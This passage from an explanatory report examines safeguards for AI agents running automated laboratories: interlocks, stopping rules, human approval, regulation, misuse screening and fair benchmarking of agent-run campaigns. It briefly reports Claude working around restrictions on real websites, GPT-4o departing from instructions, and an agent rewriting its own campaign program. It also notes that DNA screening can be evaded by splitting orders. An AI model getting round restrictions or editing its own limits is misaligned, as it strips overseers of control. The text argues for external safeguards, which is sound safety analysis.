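In a third set of experiments, the agents worked out some operating limits. An agent had to identify unknown dye mixtures using an overhead camera, one plate and a fixed number of tips. It wrote down what it learned, including the smallest volumes the robot could transfer reliably and the concentrations that saturated the camera. An agent that received these notes had an average error score of 58 on the next set of mixtures, compared with 307 for the first agent. But the mixtures were different, and another agent scored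 85 on a third set without any notes. When agents had to plan the whole experiment in one attempt, the error score was slightly worse with notes (162) than without them (142). Such notes may be useful advice, but a laboratory should not treat them as safety limits, because a later agent can misread or rewrite them.

### Interlocks during the run

Once the equipment is moving, a language model may be too slow to prevent an accident. In the dye experiment, the agent took 19 seconds on average to choose its next step, but a robot arm can hit something in a fraction of a second. Laboratories therefore need interlocks, fixed mechanisms outside the language model that block an unsafe action whatever command the model sends. Common examples are a switch that turns off a laser when someone opens the door, a cut-out that disconnects an overheated heater and a valve that releases excess pressure. Möller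 and colleagues also argue that fixed interlocks and explicit human authorisation should continue to limit agents as they gain more control over equipment.

An interlock can act only on what it senses. A temperature cut-out cannot detect a wrong reagent, and none of these devices would have prevented the foam at Genentech. Sensors also fail, so someone has to deliberately trigger each interlock from time to time to confirm that it works.

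Stopping everything can also be dangerous. If a reaction gives off heat, cutting power to the cooling pump may cause the accident that the interlock was meant to prevent. The laboratory has to define a safe stop for each procedure in advance, such as turning off the heater and reagent pumps but leaving the cooling and stirring on.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule ends or pauses a campaign when results or resource use pass a set point. Óptima's rule of stopping after five consecutive results with no yield or no signal came from the operator, who had suggested "5 or 6".

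Under another rule, the campaign program paused the campaign at the 17th measurement and did not send the result to the optimiser. The robot's analysis software had reported a yield of 25.0% but marked the result as failed, possibly because the signal was unusually broad. Óptima then gave the operator three options: discard the result, accept it if a specialist confirmed the signal, or repeat the experiment. The operator chose to repeat it. A rule like this could not have detected the failed measurements in the droplet campaign, because the program there had turned each one into an ordinary-looking number.

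Laboratories can also cap the number of experiments, the amount of a scarce reagent used or the money spent. The service that controls the equipment should count these, because programs written by an agent can miscount, as some of Óptima's did in tests. A cap limits the damage from an agent that keeps retrying, but it does not prevent a pointless campaign that stays within budget.

After a stop, the software needs an accurate record to continue from. When communication with VERID's robot failed while the agent was diluting the fourth dye, the digital twin still held the state of the first three, so the agent did not have to repeat them. After a physical fault such as a spill or a dropped plate, someone should compare the record with the deck before restarting.

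### Reviewing results: the myoglobin screen

A campaign can produce a false finding even when every earlier safeguard works. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. Google Research presented this study and VERID together in October 2026, in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. People did the laboratory work, although a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), gives the impression that VERID's robot carried out the screen.

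The agents had to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a particular protein. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. In each round, the agents designed roughly a thousand sequences across all their targets, and a company made the DNA. Researchers mixed it with magnetic beads coated in myoglobin, washed the beads and sequenced the DNA that remained. A round took about ten days and cost about $3 per sequence.

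DNA can also stick to the beads themselves or to almost any protein. As controls, the researchers tested the same DNA on bare beads and on beads coated with other proteins.

In the second round, the agents relied heavily on G-quadruplexes, a type of DNA that folds into a compact four-stranded shape. After the analysis corrected for DNA that stuck to bare beads, the share of new myoglobin designs that counted as binders fell from 10.2% to 3.7%. The round had looked successful on the myoglobin beads alone, because the share of sequences that became at least twice as common after the screen rose from 6.5% to 12.4%.

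Of the 700 sequences in the comparison, the agents had designed 183 for myoglobin and 517 for other purposes. Only 17 of the 89 that bound myoglobin had been designed for it. Cutts and colleagues report this share, 19%, as the specificity, down from 75% in the first round. If the intended target had made no difference, the share would have been about 26%, so the myoglobin designs did worse than the others at binding myoglobin. Because the measure depends on the mix of designs, comparisons between rounds are only approximate.

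An agent analysed the data and found, without human help, why some sequences bound the wrong protein. Of these, 97% were G-quadruplexes, which tend to stick to many surfaces. In the third round, the agents used other shapes for 72% of the myoglobin designs. The share of binders rose to 33.5% (184 of 549), and specificity recovered to 72%.

The agent's diagnosis was good, but it depended on the controls, which prediction software could not have replaced. Cutts and colleagues tested 12 computer-generated scores on the third-round sequences, and only two did clearly better than chance. Both measured how stably the DNA folds, without considering the protein. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, gave especially high scores to 25 of the designs, but none was a binder.

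The evidence for the false success is stronger than the evidence for the recovery. Four published myoglobin aptamers in the screen should have bound but did not, so no known binder confirmed that the screen worked for myoglobin. The team measured individual sequences separately only for another protein, thrombin. Controls can rule out only the explanations that someone has thought to test, and the team did not test whether the myoglobin aptamers also bind haemoglobin, a close relative.

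### Why safety limits belong outside the model

All these limits are easy to write into the agent's instructions, but the model may still produce a forbidden command, because instructions only change how likely each output is. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes departed from its instructions while operating the atomic force microscope. Newer models follow instructions better, but a rare failure still matters when one command can destroy a sample or hurt someone.

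A limit in a driver also stays in place when software shortens a long context, which can remove instructions. A limit outside the model is easier to test. An engineer can send a driver values just below and just above the maximum temperature and confirm that it accepts the first and rejects the second. Nobody can test every context that might lead a model to ignore a sentence about temperature, and engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model.

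In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of the reported cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. None of the cases involved a laboratory.

The limit also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. In the campaign on laser molecules, a configuration error stopped the calculations, and Óptima repaired its own evaluation program and continued without human help. That was useful, but an agent that can rewrite its campaign program can also rewrite a temperature limit stored there. Storing the limit in the device's built-in software, or in a service on another computer to which the agent can only send requests, prevents this.

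Fixed limits cannot cover every hazard, because nobody can anticipate them all. Two reagents may each be within their limits and still react violently together. A simple range check cannot detect this danger but a language model may, so it makes sense to give the model the safety information as well. Suppose the model fails to follow a limit in one of every 100 dangerous situations, and the interlock fails in one of every 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail in one of every 100,000. The second safeguard adds no protection, however, if someone has entered the same wrong number in both places.

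### Where human approval helps

Scientists disagree about how much a person should have to approve. In Virginia Tech's *Agentic science and the rise of the self-driving lab*, John Kitchin of Carnegie Mellon University calls keeping a person in the loop the most important safeguard. He argues that nobody can foresee everything that could go wrong, and that laboratories already rely on people to keep other people's work safe. The Liverpool catalysis campaign supports this view, since only human inspection caught the model's reasoning errors.

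Möller and colleagues use the same campaign, in which the model planned much faster than the chemists, to argue that people should not become the slowest part of the process. If a person has to check everything the agent does, much of the time saved is lost.

Approval slows some experiments much more than others. Taking five minutes to approve each recipe would have doubled the dye campaign from about four hours to eight. In the flow-chemistry campaign, where results arrived about once an hour, the same five minutes would have added about 8%. Waiting for the reviewer can take far longer than the review itself. A request sent at 7 p.m. and answered at 8 a.m. the next day causes a 13-hour delay, and QuEra's laser experiments sometimes sat idle overnight for this reason.

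Approval can also become a formality when it is requested often. Suppose one request in 200 contains a serious mistake and a careful check takes two minutes. The reviewer then spends almost seven hours checking, on average, for each mistake. Few people can concentrate on correct requests for that long, and many will start to approve them without reading. Even an attentive expert can overlook an omission, as the engineer testing AutoLabs did when stirring commands were missing.

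Automated checking can weaken human approval, because a researcher who knows that two models have agreed has less reason to read the procedure closely. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 translates a written procedure for a laboratory robot and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the result for missing steps, inconsistent values and wrong order. This saves work, since the researcher only has to confirm the final version and run it. In two demonstrations, Claude passed the procedure at the first attempt and the robot carried it out successfully. Neither demonstration contained a mistake, so they did not test whether Claude would catch one.

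Human approval is most useful for a few decisions with large consequences. These include the goal and the list of chemicals at the start, the first use of a new procedure, any step that uses up an irreplaceable sample, and any change to a limit. In Óptima's droplet campaign, for example, the operator approved the new upper limit for ethanol, and the program then chose mixtures within it. Ordinary code can check routine requests and send only unusual ones to a person.

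The approval also has to apply to what the robot will do. In VERID's supervised runs, the operator approved a specific script that had already passed the simulation, and the system locked the approval to that script. Without that lock, the agent could run a different version from the one the operator approved. A laboratory can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless request with a deliberate mistake and recording how often they catch the mistake.

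### Who is legally responsible

An agent has no legal duties, so responsibility stays with the people and organisations that use it. In the United States, the federal laboratory standard for hazardous chemicals requires employers to keep a written chemical hygiene plan that states when an operation needs the employer's approval before it starts. In Great Britain, the regulations on hazardous substances require employers to assess risks before work begins and to review the assessment if the work changes significantly.

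Neither set of rules exempts experiments chosen by software. An agent that can add a new solvent or raise the temperature can move a campaign outside the assessment without anyone noticing. The simplest way to comply is to limit the agent to the chemicals and conditions that the assessment covers, and to treat anything else as a new procedure that needs approval.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It deals mainly with the duties of manufacturers and sellers, while workplace-safety law still covers employers. Machines designed to work with some autonomy and to change their own behaviour must not act outside their defined task and space. If a machine-learning system that changes its own behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess the product. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a language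 model whose parameters stay fixed during use. A manufacturer can largely avoid the question by using conventional interlocks for safety functions.

The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. An apparatus that a research group builds for a single project may qualify, but an ordinary commercial pipetting robot probably does not. A laboratory can take on the manufacturer's duties if it makes a physical or digital change to a machine that the manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Connecting an agent that sends only commands the robot already accepts, within its existing limits, is unlikely to count as such a change, but disabling a guard so that an agent can work faster could well count.

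### Misuse of remote laboratories

Some laboratories run experiments for customers they never meet. Adaptyv, for example, tests proteins whose sequences people or agents submit through a website or programming interface. Someone could use such a service to make or test something harmful.

Customer screening checks who is placing the order, where they work and why they want the result. It can stop an anonymous buyer but may miss a stolen account or a trusted employee with bad intentions. If an agent places the order, the laboratory should still require a named person to be responsible for the account.

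Order screening checks what the customer wants made, for example by comparing a DNA sequence with those of known pathogens. This can catch a dangerous request from a respectable customer. But Delley and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that work like dangerous ones without closely resembling them, so they recommend tools that also consider what a sequence does. They describe such screening as a future addition to VERID. Someone could also evade screening by splitting an order among several companies so that no part looks suspicious.

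Laboratories differ in how much they check sequences before ordering them. According to 张, Google says its researchers still review sequences. But in the myoglobin study, Cutts and colleagues sent the agents' designs to the DNA manufacturer without reviewing each sequence by hand. Short strands designed to bind myoglobin pose little danger, but if a laboratory ordered more hazardous material this way, the manufacturer's screening might be the only check.

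## Judging whether an agent-run campaign was worth it

An agent can stay within every limit, find a better recipe than the laboratory's original one, and still be the wrong tool, because an ordinary optimiser, or a chemist with the same robot, might have found a better recipe with fewer resources. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% reported a direct attempt to measure how much the system had helped.

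### Setting up a fair test

A fair test starts with a measurable goal, such as a yield of at least 60%, and gives every method the same permitted ingredients, starting data and budget. If the budget limits only the number of experiments, the agent's model use does not count towards it, whereas a limit on total spending lets an optimiser run extra experiments with the money it saves on model use. The laboratory should choose one limit beforehand and record everything else.

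Adesiji and colleagues describe two common measures. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result. The enhancement factor compares their best results, $y$, after the same number of experiments, $n$:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{new}}}, \qquad EF(n) = \frac{y_{\text{new}}(n)}{y_{\text{reference}}(n)}.$$

Both depend heavily on the reference method. Researchers most often use random choice, whose performance is easy to calculate. If $F(y)$ is the share of all possible experiments with a result no better than $y$, the typical best result of $n$ random trials satisfies $F(y)^n = 1/2$. For 50 trials, that result is in the top 1.4%. Self-driving laboratories, most of them run by narrow optimisers, have a median acceleration factor of 6. An agent that is six times as efficient as random choice may therefore be no better than a narrow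 optimiser, which can run on a laptop.

An agent-run campaign should be compared mainly with a well-tuned narrow optimiser. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of year-long growing experiments that an agent cannot undo, three low-cost language models did clearly worse across 48 sites than an optimiser that started from existing knowledge and searched nearby. The models settled near a standard setting that growers already use, and they never changed their plans in response to measurements taken during the season.

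The dye experiment had the opposite result. Qin and colleagues gave the agent and a Bayesian optimiser the same robot, the same three target colours and 48 experiments per target. The agent matched the targets, within the plate reader's margin of error, after 10, 23 and 11 experiments. The optimiser needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. The optimiser spent its first 12 experiments on random mixtures, while the agent started with five planned ones, so a better start for the optimiser might have narrowed the gap. Each method also had only one campaign per target, and if the two were equally good, the agent would still come first on all three targets one time in eight.

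A laboratory should also compare the agent with in-house experts who have the same robot and budget, since they are often the realistic alternative. Results vary a good deal from person to person, so one team's result is an unreliable baseline.

Repeating the campaigns is usually the most expensive part. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods takes roughly $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ campaigns with each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between repeated campaigns. The language model's two runs in the Liverpool experiment ended 14 units apart, which suggests a $\sigma$ of very roughly 10. Detecting a difference of 10 units would then take 16 campaigns per method. Few laboratories can afford that, so it makes sense to simulate most of the repeats by looking up results in a table of past experiments, and to run only a few on real equipment. The table is cheap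 to use and its best result is known, but it cannot reproduce all the variation of a physical experiment.

Each batch should include a sample with a known result and a fresh copy of the best earlier recipe, so that a change in the equipment is not mistaken for progress. Someone, preferably from outside the team, should then repeat the winning recipe several times. If someone measured 50 identical samples with a standard error of three percentage points, chance alone would make the highest reading almost seven points too high on average.

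The record has to cover materials, machine time, staff time, money and energy, and include failed runs. Staff time, which is easy to forget, includes building the system, watching it and answering its questions. Chen and colleagues also want evaluations to report how well a system handles drifting instruments and how often it breaks a constraint.

### Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign

Möller and colleagues published detailed accounts of Óptima's five-day campaign and of a human-directed campaign on the same robot. The goal of both was to improve a reaction that uses light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorines) to a molecule.

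| | Human-directed | Óptima |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Starting material | 3.80 millimoles | 1.50 millimoles |
| Chemicals and solvents | €229.56 | €98.00 |
| Language model | none | €100.79 ($109.55) |
| Electricity for the robot (estimated) | €2.96 | €3.79 |
| Total cost | €232.51 | €202.58 |
| Robot time per experiment | 33 minutes | 89 minutes |

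Óptima used 39% as much starting material as the human-directed campaign and cost 13% less, even though the language model cost more than the chemicals. But the human-directed campaign also used Bayesian optimisation, with the operator choosing the search space, the opening experiments and when to stop. The table therefore compares two ways of running an optimiser, and provides little evidence about whether an agent chooses experiments better than a chemist.

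Óptima saved money mostly by stopping earlier. The chemicals and solvents for one experiment cost about the same in both campaigns, at €4.26 for Óptima and €4.59 for the human-directed one. By the time the human-directed campaign had spent €98 on chemicals and solvents, it had run 18 experiments and reached a yield of 63.9%, which it got in its tenth experiment. It therefore needed at most 10 experiments to reach 58.8%, while Óptima needed 21, so Óptima's acceleration factor at that yield is at most 10/21, or about 0.5.

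That figure is probably too harsh on Óptima. The 63.9% came from the human-directed campaign's opening set, before the optimiser had contributed, and that campaign did not improve on it until experiment 29. Óptima spent 14 experiments pursuing both yield and economical use of reagents, and only the last three on yield alone. Möller and colleagues do not claim that either method searches better, since each ran only once and the two searched different ranges.

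Óptima's best recipe used reactants more efficiently than the human-directed recipe. The mass of its product was 19.6% of the mass of the reactants, compared with 15.3%. But if the solvent in the reaction is also counted, Óptima's recipe needed more material per kilogram of product, 56 kilograms against 49. Neither of these totals includes the solvent that carries the samples and cleans the tubes, which makes up about 97% of the material used in an experiment.

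The accounts also leave out seven runs that Óptima submitted beyond the 23 in the table. Three gave no usable analysis, the team replaced three when it restarted the yield-only search, and one never returned a result. At €4.26 each, their chemicals and solvents would have cost about €30, which equals Óptima's entire saving. The human-directed campaign may have had similar runs.

Nobody measured staff time in either campaign. At €40 an hour, 45 minutes of staff time costs €30, so even a small difference in staff time could determine which campaign was cheaper. The operator sent Óptima 69 messages, but Óptima also wrote code that a specialist would otherwise have had to write. That code may be its most valuable contribution, and the accounts do not cover it.

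#### Energy and the break-even point

Óptima's language models read 114.5 million tokens and wrote 328,000. Of the input, 105.1 million tokens, or 92%, came from the cache. With Couch's factors, and tokens counted in millions, the energy is

$$9.4 \times 390 + 105.1 \times 39 + 0.328 \times 1{,}950 \approx 8{,}400 \text{ Wh},$$

or 8.4 kWh. Varying the cache factor over Hausfather's range gives 4.7 to 14.6 kWh.

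Óptima ran 27 fewer experiments. If an experiment uses $x$ kWh with either method, Óptima saves energy only if

$$27x > 8.4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x > 0.31 \text{ kWh}.$$

Depending on the cache factor, this break-even point is between 0.17 and 0.54 kWh. A furnace run that uses 12 kWh would be well above it, while a few minutes of pipetting would be below it.

At the price Möller and colleagues assumed, the flow-chemistry robot's €2.96 of electricity for the 50 human-directed experiments equals 14.5 kWh, or 0.29 kWh per experiment. Óptima's 23 experiments kept the robot in use for longer, so they used an estimated 18.5 kWh. The language models bring the total to about 27 kWh, nearly twice that of the human-directed campaign.

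The robot times are not strictly comparable, because Óptima's include setup and checks, whereas the team worked out the human-directed times from the intervals between measurements. If Óptima's experiments had also used 0.29 kWh each, its total would have been about 15 kWh, roughly the same as the human-directed campaign's. Either way, there is no sign that Óptima saved electricity. It also used the robot for longer, 34 hours in total compared with about 27 for the human-directed campaign.

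Óptima's lower yield weakens the case further. The break-even calculation counts the 27 experiments as avoided, which assumes that both campaigns achieved the same result. But the human-directed campaign had passed Óptima's best yield by its tenth experiment, after using about 3 kWh. If the laboratory had set a goal of 60%, Óptima would have failed, and its energy per successful goal would be undefined. Each use of Óptima's recipe also takes 21% more of the main starting material to make the same amount of product, because the yield is 58.8% instead of 70.9%, though the recipe uses less of the other reagents.

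### Protein production at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger campaign, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's remotely operated laboratory in Boston. The aim was to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the extracted contents of bacteria instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds over six months, with 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes.)

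The best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698). It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The controls were good. The team tested each recipe in four wells, included positive and negative controls and samples of purified protein on every plate, and repeated the best recipes in larger plates and tubes.

The baseline is the weak point, because Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's output from the published report instead of testing that recipe alongside their own. If Ginkgo's bacterial extract is more productive than the earlier team's, part of the 27% is due to the extract rather than the recipe.

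By the published figures, the new recipe makes 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, or about $1,283 per litre. That is 23% less than the older recipe's $1,676, and the rest of the 40% reduction in cost per gram comes from higher output. The extract and DNA account for over 90% of the older recipe's cost, and the new recipe uses less of both. However, Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. It found other ingredients that kept output high with less extract and DNA, which is useful but narrower than the headline suggests.

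People also improved the system during the campaign. They changed some of the stock solutions after GPT-5 pointed out that repeated wells varied too much, and they bought extra reagents that it suggested. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the extract. At the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the report on the best published recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5. Rerunning some of GPT-5's earlier recipes with the new extract would have helped separate the causes.

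Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols and prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. Software checked each design before it could run on the robots, and the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the check. Only 2 of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose.

The result may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on 12 others, a standard test clearly showed only six, although a more sensitive test detected nine.

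Whether the campaign paid for itself depends on how much protein a laboratory makes. The 480 plates held about 3.7 litres of reaction mixture, worth roughly $4,800 at $1,300 per litre. At a saving of $276 per gram, a laboratory would have to make about 17 grams to recover the cost of the ingredients alone. Smith and colleagues do not report other costs, such as staff hours, robot time, tokens and energy. They also did not test an optimiser or a team of biochemists on the same number of plates for comparison, although researchers had already used machine learning to improve this process. Smith and colleagues all work or have worked for the two companies, which paid for the study.

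### The 10,080-reaction chemistry study

OpenAI's work on the Chan–Lam coupling, where GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant, has a better baseline. The model worked with Maria, Molecule.one's AI system and automated laboratory. *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues) describes two rounds of tests on 96 pairs of starting materials, with 53 sets of conditions tried on every pair in the first round and 52 in the second.

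The first round tested ten oxidants against a control with no added oxidant. Only TEMPO clearly helped, and several others made the yield much worse. In the second round, the best conditions with TEMPO raised the average yield by about half and the number of pairs with a yield above 30% from 15 to 36. Since the comparison used the same robot and much the same materials, it is good evidence that TEMPO caused the improvement.

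Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand on a larger scale with 14 pairs of starting materials, and TEMPO helped in 11. The team had picked four of the 14 because they did well with TEMPO on the robot, which made a good result more likely. But TEMPO also helped in eight of the other ten, nine of which included a starting material that the robot had never tested. Four outside experts read the paper and considered the finding new, but no independent laboratory had reproduced it when OpenAI announced it in June 2026.

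Comparing yields with TEMPO and with no oxidant doesn't show how GPT-5.4 compares with chemists. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) compares the 10,080 reactions with what one chemist could run at three a day. Chemists with automated equipment would be a fairer comparison. Gandhi, Strambeanu, Doyle and colleagues (2025) had already run 3,904 reactions of this type in a human-led study, and Rzymkowski and colleagues used those results to choose their starting conditions.

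Chemists played a large part in choosing the experiments. They wrote the prompts, GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and the chemists picked four to test. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* shows that after the first phase, the chemists told the model to keep the same starting materials but explore different reaction conditions. TEMPO appeared only after that instruction, and the model treated it as an uncertain way to study the mechanism. The document is a rewritten summary, so it is only a rough guide to how the model reached the idea.

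Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery. If he is right, much of the credit belongs to a laboratory with the capacity to test unlikely ideas. Chemists with the same capacity might have tried TEMPO too, especially since one of the first papers on the reaction had already tested it on a few examples.

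OpenAI reports that experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved the third, but it has not published the data, so TEMPO is the only one of the four that outsiders can judge. The reports also give no figures for tokens, energy, money or staff hours. GPT-5.4 may have used a lot of energy writing thousands of proposals before the first experiment. But chemists can now add TEMPO without using an agent, and 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a much cheaper relative, worked almost as well. If other laboratories reproduce the result and use it widely, the energy and money spent on the campaign would be small per use, even if the total was high.
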